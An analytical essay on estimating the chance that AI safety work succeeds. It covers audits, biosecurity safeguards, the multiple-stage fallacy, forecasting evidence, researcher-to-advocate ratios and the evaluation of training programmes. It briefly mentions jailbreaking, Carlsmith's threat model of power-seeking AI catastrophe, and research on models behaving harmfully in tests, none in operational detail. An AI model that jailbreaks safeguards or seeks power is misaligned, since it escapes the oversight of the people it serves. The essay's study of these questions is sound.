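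None of these studies asked anyone to predict whether a particular company would give up revenue after an audit. They mostly concern average results across hundreds or thousands of people, or computer programs that researchers can rerun, while step 4 depends on one decision by a few managers. Experiments are unlikely to provide this evidence soon. Duckworth and Milkman point out that it is much easier to randomly assign text messages than laws and policies.

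### Forecasting the final effect directly

Another approach is to skip the individual steps and ask people how much an intervention would change the final harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) did this for biological weapons. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments on world affairs. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first with no added assumptions and then assuming that AI had reached various abilities.

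One supposition was that AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems in laboratory experiments. Another was that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus. For the second, participants also estimated the risk if two sets of safeguards were in place. AI companies would keep their most advanced models private and protect them against *jailbreaking*, the use of prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders.

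| What participants had to suppose | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the laboratory test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts thus expected the safeguards to remove most of the added risk. Their estimate of the benefit can help someone decide which safeguards to promote, and can also help check a map. If multiplying out the map's steps for the same safeguards gives a tiny benefit, either the map is missing a route or the experts have missed an obstacle.

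The estimates assume that the safeguards exist, so a group campaigning for a law on DNA orders would still have to estimate the chance that its campaign changes the law. The estimates may also include effects that the safeguards don't cause. Governments that agree to check DNA orders may be more careful about biological risks in general, and forecasters may have factored some of that extra care into the 0.4 percent. Direct estimates also don't show which step people doubt, so they do little to help improve the work.

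As with audits, a year without a disaster would be weak evidence. The chance of getting through 2028 without such an epidemic is 98.75 percent if the true risk is 1.25 percent, and 99.6 percent if it is 0.4 percent.

Participants made some predictions that could be checked sooner. Most thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. That error concerned the speed of AI progress, so the estimates of risk could still be sound.

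A later trial tested one of the middle steps, whether access to AI makes people better at laboratory work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters predicted its results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. They also said that if a future repeat found that AI made people five times as successful, they would expect an outbreak to be about twice as likely.

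## How the number of steps affects the chance of success

To find the chance that a whole route works, multiply the plausibilities of its steps. For a route with three steps A, B and C, the *product rule* is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The rule is a theorem of probability. It holds even when the steps influence one another, because each number is the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. If the answer looks absurd, either the numbers or the map is wrong. The table gives the results for routes whose steps are all equally plausible.

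| Plausibility of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

The next table applies the rule to the five steps of the audit example, again with invented numbers. The figure for step 4 is between the 41 and 55 percent from the earlier calculation.

| Causal step | Plausibility | Still on course, out of 100 dangerous models |
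|---|---|---|
| 1. Auditors get access in time | 0.8 | 80 |
| 2. Their tests detect the danger | 0.5 | 40 |
| 3. The developer or a regulator accepts the finding | 0.6 | 24 |
| 4. The developer delays the release or changes the safeguards | 0.5 | 12 |
| 5. This prevents serious harm that would otherwise have occurred | 0.3 | 3.6 |

The product is 0.036, so audits would prevent serious harm from about one dangerous model in 28, even though four of the five steps each have at least a 50% chance of working. The value of the audits also depends on how much harm each success prevents.

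### The case against long chains

If a plan depends on ten independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of working, it has only about a one in three chance of success. The plan will probably fail even though each step is likely to work.

Long chains also tend to take longer, and many interventions have a deadline. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI to write 1,499 questions about future events. Some were about whether a big institution would carry out a plan within three months of announcing it, and the answer was almost always no. An extra step that needs a decision from such an institution can make the chain miss its deadline, even if the institution eventually makes the right decision.

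Small errors in the estimate for each step also grow when the steps are multiplied together. Six steps at 0.9 give an overall chance of 0.53, while six at 0.8 give 0.26, about half as much. Few people could tell a 90 percent step from an 80 percent one by judgement, and checking takes a lot of data. Bosse and colleagues point out that a researcher needs the outcomes of many questions even to tell a sound 70 percent forecast from a poor 60 percent one.

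Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If all six steps have a 0.9 chance and someone estimates three at 0.8 and three at 1, the product is 0.51, close to the true 0.53. But the people who predicted the nudge and gym experiments mostly erred in the same direction, and such errors compound. In the audit example, the true chance is 1.1 percent if every figure is 0.1 too high and 9.1 percent if every figure is 0.1 too low, so the 3.6 percent estimate should be quoted with that range.

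### The multiple-stage fallacy

Other critics complain that multiplying probabilities makes likely events look very unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, named this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone lists the stages an event has to pass through, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. People can do this to almost any event, including ones that later happen.

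His example was a forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, or 1.6 percent for all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Trump then had a 25 percent chance by Silver's figures (0.5 × 0.5), but people betting on prediction markets put it at about 75 percent.

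Trump's victory does not prove the first forecast wrong, because events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25 and 75 percent is better evidence that it was. Silver's figures for the last two stages should have assumed that Trump had already won the early contests, which would have made him a strong favourite. But correcting only those two stages raises the original forecast to just 4.7 percent. According to Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Silver later thought that he should have started at 10 to 12 percent. That would have required about 0.7 for each stage instead of 0.5, which again shows how much a modest error in each stage can change the result. Silver also conceded that he had not built a real statistical model and had "acted like a pundit", so the case is a poor test of what a careful forecaster could do with the same six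 stages.

Yudkowsky described three errors behind forecasts that multiply the probabilities of several stages. One is that people use unconditional probabilities, as if the earlier stages were still in doubt when the later ones took place. Even people who know to use conditional probabilities tend to adjust too little, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their minds less than watching him do it.

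People are also reluctant to give high probabilities, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. Someone who never gives a step more than 0.8 cannot give a ten-step chain more than an 11 percent chance, however solid it is. A motivated sceptic can exploit this by listing more steps.

The third error is to ignore alternative routes. If an event can happen in other ways, it doesn't require every listed stage. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method.

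Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) defended multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, after Yudkowsky had called one of his estimates an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman had used this method to estimate the chance that *cryonics*, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future technology will revive them, would work for him. He replied that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained, and that he had looked for alternative routes and found none with a meaningful chance. He also said he was not a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. He admitted that it is hard to imagine fully what the world would be like if several surprising things had already happened. His first attempt, he acknowledged, had also included so many categories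 of "other" problems that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure.

Kaufman's best argument was that businesses use the method all the time. A company that sells things online estimates what share of visitors will look at a product, what share of those will put it in a basket, and what share of those will pay. He said that this predicts sales much better than a single guess does, though he gave no figures. The company avoids two of the errors Yudkowsky described almost automatically. Its percentages are conditional because it counts only the visitors who reached each stage, and they come from thousands of visitors, so they aren't affected by people's reluctance to write down a probability as high as 0.95. Auditors of AI models have neither advantage, so the example is a good reason to collect counts for the steps of an audit, but a weaker reason to trust five guesses multiplied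 together.

Some users of the method have checked their own estimates for the fallacy. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of a long series of conditional steps to forecast when AI would transform the world. They asked whether their framework was a trick, and acknowledged that it made small probabilities "nearly guaranteed". As one check, they applied the same steps to the year 2100 and gave much higher probabilities to those involving hardware and software research. This showed that they would use larger numbers when they thought the facts supported them, but it could not reveal a route to that outcome that their steps left out. A funder could run a similar check on the audit map by applying its five steps to safety inspections in an industry where inspections are known to work. If the probabilities still multiplied to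 a tiny number, the funder's estimates would be too low.

### What the early steps reveal about the later ones

A later argument about the fallacy draws on *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022). The report broke the route to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into several premises, for example that people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI systems and that making those systems safe will be hard. Reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities for the premises. A critic of the method found that reviewers who gave a high probability for one premise tended to give high probabilities for others.

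The critic put almost no weight on the statistics, partly because the correlations were not independent of one another. But one would expect this pattern if each reviewer had a general outlook that influenced all their answers. In that case, a sceptic who sees the first three premises come true also gains evidence that the people who expected them are better judges than they had seemed. The sceptic should move towards those people's view of the fourth premise, even without understanding how they reached it.

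The audit example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half of all developers are careful and half are careless. For simplicity, let every step have a 0.9 chance of success with a careful developer and a 0.3 chance with a careless one. Auditors who don't know which kind they have should give the first step a 0.6 chance. If they use 0.6 for all five steps, they get a 0.08 chance that every step works. The right answer is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, which is 0.30, almost four times as high. Each step that works makes it more likely that the developer is careful, so the chance that the next step works rises from 0.6 to 0.75 and then to 0.84.

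The same arithmetic affects how a funder should combine estimates from different people. If one adviser gives 0.9 for each of five steps and another gives 0.3, averaging their estimates for each step and then multiplying gives 0.08. Multiplying each adviser's estimates first and then averaging the two results gives 0.30. The second method is better if the funder thinks that one adviser has the right general picture but doesn't know which.

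Dependence between steps can also lower the probabilities of later steps. The flaws that outside auditors find most easily are probably ones the company's own testers would have found anyway. Success at step 2 is therefore evidence that step 5 is less likely to work, because the company would have prevented the harm without the audit.

### Why counting steps proves little

In the first table, a chain of ten steps with a 0.9 chance each is more likely to succeed than a chain of three steps with a 0.5 chance each. A longer chain can therefore have a better chance of success than a shorter one, even if both maps are equally detailed.

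Describing the same route in more detail should not change its chance of success. Step 2 of the audit, detection, has a plausibility of 0.5. It could be split into three steps: the auditors choose the right tests (0.8), get the model to show what it can do (0.7) and read the results correctly (0.9). These multiply to 0.504, so the overall chance stays at 3.6 percent. If someone instead gives each of the three new steps 0.5, as Silver did with his stages, detection falls to 0.125 and the whole route to 0.9 percent, even though the audit is the same. As people divide a step more finely, they have to give the pieces higher numbers. To keep a product of 0.5, three equal pieces need about 0.79 each and ten need about 0.93.

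Adding steps to a theory of change lowers its chance of success only when the steps add new ways to fail. Suppose the auditors work through the law instead of persuading the developer directly. Legislators then have to take up the finding, a majority has to vote for a bill, and a regulator has to enforce it. None of these decisions was implicit in the original steps, and any of them could go wrong. The legal route may still be better, because a regulator's order is harder to ignore than a recommendation. The developer would be more likely to comply, which could make up for the added steps.

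Dividing a step into smaller ones sometimes reveals an obstacle that the estimator had forgotten. Someone who gave detection a probability of 0.5 might realise, after dividing it into three steps, that the auditors have no good way of getting the model to show what it can do. They should then lower their estimate because of what they have learned, rather than because there are more steps. The same exercise could just as well have given them a reason to be more confident.

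### Several routes to the same result

A map with more than one route is more likely to succeed than any of its routes alone. Suppose two routes each have a 0.2 chance of working. If they are independent, meaning that the success of one gives no information about the other, the chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the chance that at least one works is 0.36.

Most routes in the audit map are not independent, because they share the steps of access and detection. In the figures above, these two steps have a combined chance of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Suppose that two routes both need them, and that each route has a further 0.5 chance after that. Each still has a 0.2 chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now

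0.4 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30.

A third route of the same kind raises the chance of success to 0.35, and ten routes raise it to almost 0.40. It can't exceed 0.40, because every route fails if the auditors lack access or miss the danger. If ten routes were independent and each had a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 0.89.

For this reason, a route that avoids the weak point is worth more than another that passes through it. In the audit map, one such route is that companies take more care because they expect an audit. If this route had a 0.2 chance of success and were independent of the other two, it would raise the total chance from 0.30 to 0.44. In practice it would not be fully independent, since a company that never lets auditors in has no reason to expect an audit.

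Yudkowsky's warning about ignored routes applies to theories of change, but only for routes that begin with the intervention's own work. When someone forecasts an event, every way it could happen adds to its probability, whatever the cause. Carlsmith described the estimates from his premises as lower bounds because a catastrophe could occur even if some of the premises were false, though the critic who compared his reviewers thought such cases fairly unlikely. An intervention gets no credit for routes that begin elsewhere, so the chance that hospitals fix their software in time belongs in step 5, where it lowers the figure.

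Estimators can also easily count an alternative twice. The 0.6 for step 3 already covers acceptance by either the developer or a regulator, so an estimator who adds a separate route for the regulator's acceptance has to remove it from step 3 first.

### How people judge joint events

Experiments on judgement suggest that people overrate long plans when they don't multiply the chances of the steps. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between gambles on a single event and gambles on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) describe the choices in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row, putting the marble back each time, from a bag that was 90 percent red. Most preferred the seven draws, although these had a 0.48 chance of success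 and the single draw had a 0.50 chance. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red, although that bet had a 0.52 chance.

The differences are so small that the mistakes would have cost the players little. But Tversky and Kahneman propose one explanation for both mistakes, which is that people start from the chance of a single draw, 90 or 10 percent, and adjust it too little. They expect the same habit to make people too hopeful about plans, in which every step has to work, and too relaxed about complex systems such as nuclear reactors, in which one failed part may be enough to cause an accident.

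Steps in a theory of change differ from the marble bets because each step is usually a one-off event and often helps to cause the next. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared repeated events with one-off events, and causally linked events with unlinked ones. The results suggested that people use different strategies in different situations, so the size of the bias may be different for a chain of decisions by a company than for the marble bets.

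These findings are compatible with Yudkowsky's, because the same person may overrate an audit programme when judging it as a whole and then underrate it after multiplying five cautious estimates.

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) found that *unpacking* an event, which means listing the specific forms it could take, makes people judge it more likely. Unpacking the alternative to the event makes them judge it less likely.

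Doctors are prone to this too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors estimated the chances of two named illnesses and "none of the above", and on average they gave "none of the above" 50 percent. The other half saw a list with three more illnesses. Their estimates for those three and "none of the above" added up to 69 percent, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The first group gave gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, a 31 percent chance, and the second group gave it 16 percent.

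In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. The four averages should have added up to 100 percent but came to 164. Medical students considered only two possibilities, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, and their average estimates added up to 99 percent. People seem to overrate possibilities that are described explicitly compared with those left vague.

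A discussion of a theory of change can go wrong in the same way. A critic who lists eight reasons why the developer might ignore a finding will make failure seem more likely, even to listeners who had already allowed for failure, and a supporter can make success seem more likely by listing eight ways an audit might help. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, and to unpack the alternatives to the diagnosis they favour. Before anyone estimates the chance of success, a funder could ask for equally detailed descriptions of how an audit might succeed and how it might fail.

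### Whether splitting a forecast makes it more accurate

Professional risk assessors often divide a problem into steps. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends this for AI, on the grounds that even experts struggle to estimate the probability of an entire complex scenario at once. There is surprisingly little evidence, for such a popular method, that it makes the final estimate more accurate.

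The older studies mostly concern quantities. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong expected that splitting an estimate into factors and multiplying them would help only when the answer was extreme and very uncertain. An example might be the number of litres of paint a country uses in a year, where a first guess could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting improved accuracy on nine problems of this kind but not on six others. A probability of 0.036 is fairly extreme, but the chance of success at a single step usually isn't. This is a modest argument for splitting the whole route into steps, but not for splitting each step further.

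Forecasting tournaments ought to provide better evidence. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner treated breaking a question into parts as a key to superforecasters' success in their 2015 book on the subject. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to look for 60 patterns of reasoning in 55,463 written explanations from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Breaking the problem into parts appeared in fewer than 1 percent of them, too few for the researchers to test whether it went with better forecasts. Half of the explanations had no more than 35 words, so some forecasters may have broken the question into parts without writing this down.

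Researchers have also tried the method on AI models. They usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over many questions, so lower scores are better. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 additions to a plain request for a forecast, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions. Telling the models to break the event into parts worsened the score by 0.007, and telling them to build the estimate from simpler quantities worsened it by 0.008, but both differences were small enough to be chance. Telling them to reason in the style of Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, clearly worsened the score, by 0.03.

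Bosse and colleagues got a better result with newer models. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five smaller questions whose answers would be informative. OpenAI's GPT-5 researched these and forecast the answers, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro then used this material to make the final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. In repeated random samples of the results, the forecasts with smaller questions scored better 94.4 percent of the time. The gain came from better calibration, which means that events given a 70 percent chance, for example, happened closer to 70 percent of the time.

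This result gives some support to investigating each step of a theory of change before judging the whole route. It doesn't show that the product of the steps is the best final estimate, because Gemini 3 Pro was given the smaller forecasts as background and could weigh them freely instead of multiplying them. The smaller questions also brought extra research, some of it two days more recent, which alone might explain the improvement.

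AI models can also help with the multiplication, as long as their answers are consistent with one another. They now rarely make crude mistakes. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five recent models rated two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone in 0 to 10 percent of the English test items, and three of the five never did so. But models are still inconsistent in subtler ways. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the chances of various events based on stock returns, and calculated how much a gambler could be certain of winning by betting against the answers. The gambler would have no guaranteed profit against a consistent forecaster, but could make substantial guaranteed profits against the models. These profits were larger when the events had more logical connections with one another. Adding irrelevant details to the questions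 could make the inconsistency ten times worse.

The steps of a theory of change are connected in many ways. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that if a forecaster's probabilities are inconsistent, the answer depends on how the question is divided. A funder can check for this by asking for the chance of the whole route in one conversation and the chance of each step in another, then comparing the first answer with the product of the step probabilities. A large gap means that at least one of the numbers is wrong, though not necessarily the product.

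## Indirect work: how effect is diluted or multiplied on the way

A causal step has an effect of some size as well as a chance of working. For example, an official may be certain to read a report but do almost nothing differently afterwards.

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, treats deep canvassing, in which campaigners have long personal conversations with voters on their doorsteps, as the most effective known form of persuasion. Yet Segerie cites a finding that ten minutes of it shifts attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the range of opinion past about 3 percent of other people. Segerie concludes that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing, and that people need to hear the same message several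 times from independent sources.

The size of an effect matters even more when the work only helps somebody else to act. In the audit example, if a researcher designs a better test that raises the plausibility of detection from 0.5 to 0.6, audits prevent serious harm from 4.3 of every 100 dangerous models instead of 3.6. If the test raises detection only to 0.51, the gain is a tenth as large, even if every auditor is certain to use it. The gain also depends on how much auditing there is. For the same amount of research, the test that raises detection to 0.6 prevents an average of 0.7 more cases of serious harm across 100 dangerous models, but only 0.07 across ten.

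*Distance* is the number of other people or groups who have to act before the final decision. In the audit example, that decision is the developer's choice about the release. Auditors who report directly to the managers making it are at distance 0. The researcher who designs tests is at distance 1, because the auditors have to use them, and a programme that trains such researchers is at distance 2. Chain length differs because it also counts steps that involve nobody new, such as a test detecting a danger. Each extra person may ignore the work or use only part of it, which dilutes its effect. But one person's work can also help many others, which multiplies its effect.

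### The case for moving researchers into advocacy

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small advocacy group in Washington called the Center for AI Policy, argued that American AI governance had far too many researchers. (*AI governance* is work on the laws and institutions that control how companies develop and use AI.)

His first premise is that the central problem is developers' incentives to release powerful systems whether or not they are safe. Governments can change those incentives but more knowledge will not, so he concludes that the main job is persuading politicians to act. Research then affects the future only by making the people who persuade them more effective.

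His second premise is that the value of such help depends on how many people receive it. It makes sense for one worker on a building site of 1,000 to survey full-time, but it would be foolish for one of two friends building houses alone. An extra builder, by contrast, adds about as much as the previous one until the site is full.

Green-Lowe also argues that help shrinks as it passes through more people. Someone training for a marathon, for example, can go for a run, buy better shoes, read reviews of shoes, install a browser that loads the reviews faster, or learn HTML to choose a better browser. Learning HTML might help slightly, but a coach would need hundreds of thousands of runners before it was worth asking one of them to do it.

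He sorts work on AI governance into five levels according to how far it is from changing developers' incentives.

| Level | Kind of work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Government | Changing the rules developers face | Passing a law, enforcing a regulation |
| 1. Politics | Persuading the government to act | Meeting officials, writing open letters, filing lawsuits |
| 2. Drafting | Preparing what advocates will promote | Model laws, draft treaties, opinion polls |
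| 3. Commentary | Suggesting or assessing policies | A paper on how much computing power should trigger regulation |
| 4. Theorising | General analysis and prediction | An overview of catastrophic risks, a forecast of AI's effect on productivity |

These levels measure distance from the developer's decision. A theorist's work can affect that decision only if commentators, drafters, advocates and the government all act. Green-Lowe does not insist on the exact number of levels, and says auditors might belong in level 0 if developers came to need private accreditation.

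His remaining premise is his count of the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He thought most of the research was at level 3 or 4. He concluded that as many academic researchers as possible should become advocates, that 10 or 20 percent of the field might do drafting, and that the remaining researchers should choose topics closer to a decision.

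Green-Lowe counted people using organisations' websites and LinkedIn, and classified them mainly by job title. He divided managers' time according to what their staff did, and support staff according to the organisation's mix of work. He left out government employees, most professors, technical researchers and organisations that mainly recruit or train people. He did not publish the list of names, for privacy, but was confident that the true ratio of researchers to advocates was between 3 and 4. Some researchers also meet politicians, so he tried assuming that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective at it per hour as an advocate. That still left almost three researchers for each advocate.

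The count also omits the ten people at Green-Lowe's own organisation, because the organisation was running out of money. Adding all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. Green-Lowe had a personal stake in the argument, since most of the big AI safety funders had turned his organisation down, but a moderate error in the count would not overturn the argument.

He bases his claim that politicians lack basic information, not new research, on his own meetings. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is.

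### Two formulas for the best split

A simple formula expresses the reasoning about builders and surveyors. Suppose that N people work on a problem and C of them do the central work. Each of the others raises every central worker's output by a fraction k. If a central worker with no help produces one unit, total output is

C × (1 + k(N − C)).

Moving one person into central work adds that person's output but takes a little help away from everyone else. The two effects balance when

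C = N/2 + 1/(2k).

If this comes to more than N, everybody should do central work.

Green-Lowe counted about 260 people. Suppose each researcher makes every advocate 1 percent more effective (k = 0.01, an invented figure). The best split is then 180 advocates and 80 researchers, who would produce 324 units of output. In the proportions Green-Lowe found, the same 260 people would be 56 advocates and 204 researchers, and would produce 170 units. On these assumptions he is right, and the field could nearly double its output by moving people from research to advocacy.

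But this *helper formula* always assigns more than half of the staff to advocacy, because N/2 + 1/(2k) is greater than N/2 for any positive k. Even if each researcher doubled the output of every advocate, slightly more than half of the staff would still be advocates.

Other formulas allow support staff to outnumber central staff. Suppose that output is

Cᵃ × Sᵇ,

where S is the number of support staff. Here 10 percent more central workers raise output by about 10 × a percent, and 10 percent more support staff raise it by about 10 × b percent. Moving one person from support to central work raises output by a proportion of about a/C and lowers it by about b/S. These are equal when the ratio of C to S is a to b. If b is three times a, the best split of 260 people is 65 advocates and 195 researchers, which is close to what Green-Lowe found. An operating theatre works somewhat like this. Several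 people support one surgeon, because the surgeon can do little without an anaesthetist or sterile instruments.

Green-Lowe has described the value of AI governance work as roughly the quality of the ideas multiplied by the power of the advocacy. If quality were proportional to the number of researchers and power to the number of advocates, a and b would both be 1. The best split would then be half and half, which still means moving many researchers, but fewer than the helper formula suggests.

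The two formulas are closer than they look. With k at 0.01, the helper formula is the same as

0.01 × C × (100 + S).

This is the product formula with a and b both equal to 1, except that advocates start with the equivalent of 100 researchers' work already done. A large stock of usable research therefore strengthens the case for moving people. Green-Lowe thinks the stock is large, because many policy ideas have sat online for years with nobody to promote them. Funders could check this by asking advocates how often they have lacked a proposal or an answer they needed in a meeting. The formulas show which facts the right ratio depends on, but they cannot settle it, because no such survey seems to exist and nobody appears to have measured k, a or b.

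### Replies to the argument

One reply is that many people can use the same research result. Segerie largely agrees with Green-Lowe and wants one to three advocates per researcher, yet he uses the same paper, on AI models that behave harmfully in tests, in all his presentations to policymakers. The helper formula already allows for advocates sharing a result, but regulators, companies and other researchers can also use one without an advocate. Green-Lowe answers that the first study of a question may be extremely useful and the 200th much less so. If he is right, the reply is a better reason to choose research topics carefully than to employ more researchers.

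Research may also find that a policy is harmful, a possibility both formulas leave out by assuming that more advocacy always does more good. Suppose a proposed policy has a 30 percent chance of doing one unit of harm and otherwise does one unit of good. Promoting it is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 units on average. If a study could reveal the answer beforehand, advocates would drop the policy when it was harmful, and the average would rise to 0.7, making the work of every advocate for the policy 75 percent more valuable.

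With a 5 percent chance of harm, the same study would add less than 6 percent. Green-Lowe's view is close to this case, since he believes almost any AI policy would be a major improvement on having none. Segerie is less sure and says he might be wrong about whether some kinds of regulation do more good than harm. The work he would like to fund includes research that could "flip the strategy's sign".

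The formulas also treat people as interchangeable. Green-Lowe says that the best advocates are usually extroverts who enjoy keeping up with lots of strangers, and that people who have chosen research rarely have these traits. He says this to explain why researchers make poor part-time advocates, but it also counts against moving them into advocacy full time. Segerie is more hopeful because he has seen people with technical backgrounds do well at advocacy, especially when working with someone who has experience of institutions.

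The helper formula can include this difference. With 56 advocates and 204 researchers at the start, and k still 0.01, the result depends on how effective the researchers who switch are. If they are half as effective as existing advocates, the best plan is to move 96 people instead of 124, and output rises by 27 percent instead of 90. If they are less than about 18 percent as effective, nobody should move. Green-Lowe's recommendation therefore holds even with a fairly large loss of skill, but most of the benefit is lost.

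### Training programmes for researchers

According to Segerie, Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving has argued that many people about to join AI safety research organisations would do more good by building the field's capacity. Training programmes, which are one way to do this, are further from any decision than research is, but a small staff can train dozens of researchers a year.

A programme can add far fewer people to the field than the number of its trainees who find jobs. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people complete a programme and 80 go on to work in AI safety. If half of the 80 would have done so anyway, and half of the remaining 40 took jobs that employers would otherwise have given to equally good candidates, the programme has added 20 people. Weiss worried about this kind of displacement in job training. It is a serious possibility in AI safety too, because one review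 estimated that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), who cites this estimate in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, notes that the review also found the field short of senior mentors and experienced managers rather than junior researchers.

MATS, one of the largest programmes, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. In its summer 2026 call for applicants, MATS reported 446 fellows over four years and said that about 80 percent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. It later gave a figure of 75 percent on its website for everyone who attended before 2026.

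Seventy-two alumni of the first four MATS programmes, or 46 percent of those eligible, replied to a 2024 MATS survey. Of those who replied, 49 percent were working or interning on making AI safe and 29 percent were researching it independently. The combined 78 percent could be too high if successful alumni were more likely to reply. Among all eligible alumni, the figure would be 36 percent if no non-respondents were doing such work and 90 percent if all of them were, though both extremes are unlikely. An analysis of a later MATS survey warns that its respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

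In the 2024 survey, 78 percent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but the combined figure doesn't show how many answered only "possibly". In a separate MATS report on the winter 2023–24 programme, 24 percent of participants said they might otherwise have researched alignment independently, and 21 percent said they might have worked at a technology company on something else. Participants could choose more than one answer.

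In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have attended without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that most people this motivated would have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it helps them. But people might also be willing to attend without pay because they expect the mentoring to help them a great deal.

Training can also backfire if it prepares people to make AI more powerful without making it safer. MATS lists three alumni who described their work as AI capabilities, including two on the team that does the initial training of models at the AI company Anthropic. Two of the three replied too late to be counted in the main results, so only 1.4 percent of respondents in those results do this kind of work.

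### The missing comparison with rejected applicants

Thomas-Walters, a professional programme evaluator, checked what 17 AI safety training programmes had published about their results. Funders had spent at least $70 million on such programmes. None of the 17 had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave the full cost of each outcome. After her article appeared, another programme, ML4Good, published an assessment with a response rate and costs, and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

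AI Safety Camp commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. But Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* had no comparison group, and it warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety and might have entered the field anyway.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were just above a programme's cut-off with those just below it, a method called *regression discontinuity*. The two groups should be similar, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme. This relies on selection being imprecise near the cut-off, and there is some evidence that it is. In an analysis of its selection process, MATS (2026) found that information from application forms explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort.

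For its summer 2026 programme, MATS had about 2,200 applicants, made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. The waiting list is an obvious comparison group, but a small one. If 75 percent of the people with offers and 60 percent of those on the waiting list later worked in AI safety, the difference of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends combining data from several programmes.

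Rejected applicants may also join a different programme. In Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, a dataset of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 21.5 percent had attended more than one. Comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones who trained elsewhere would measure the benefit of MATS over another programme, which is smaller than its benefit over no training. The overlap also means two programmes can count the same person as a success.

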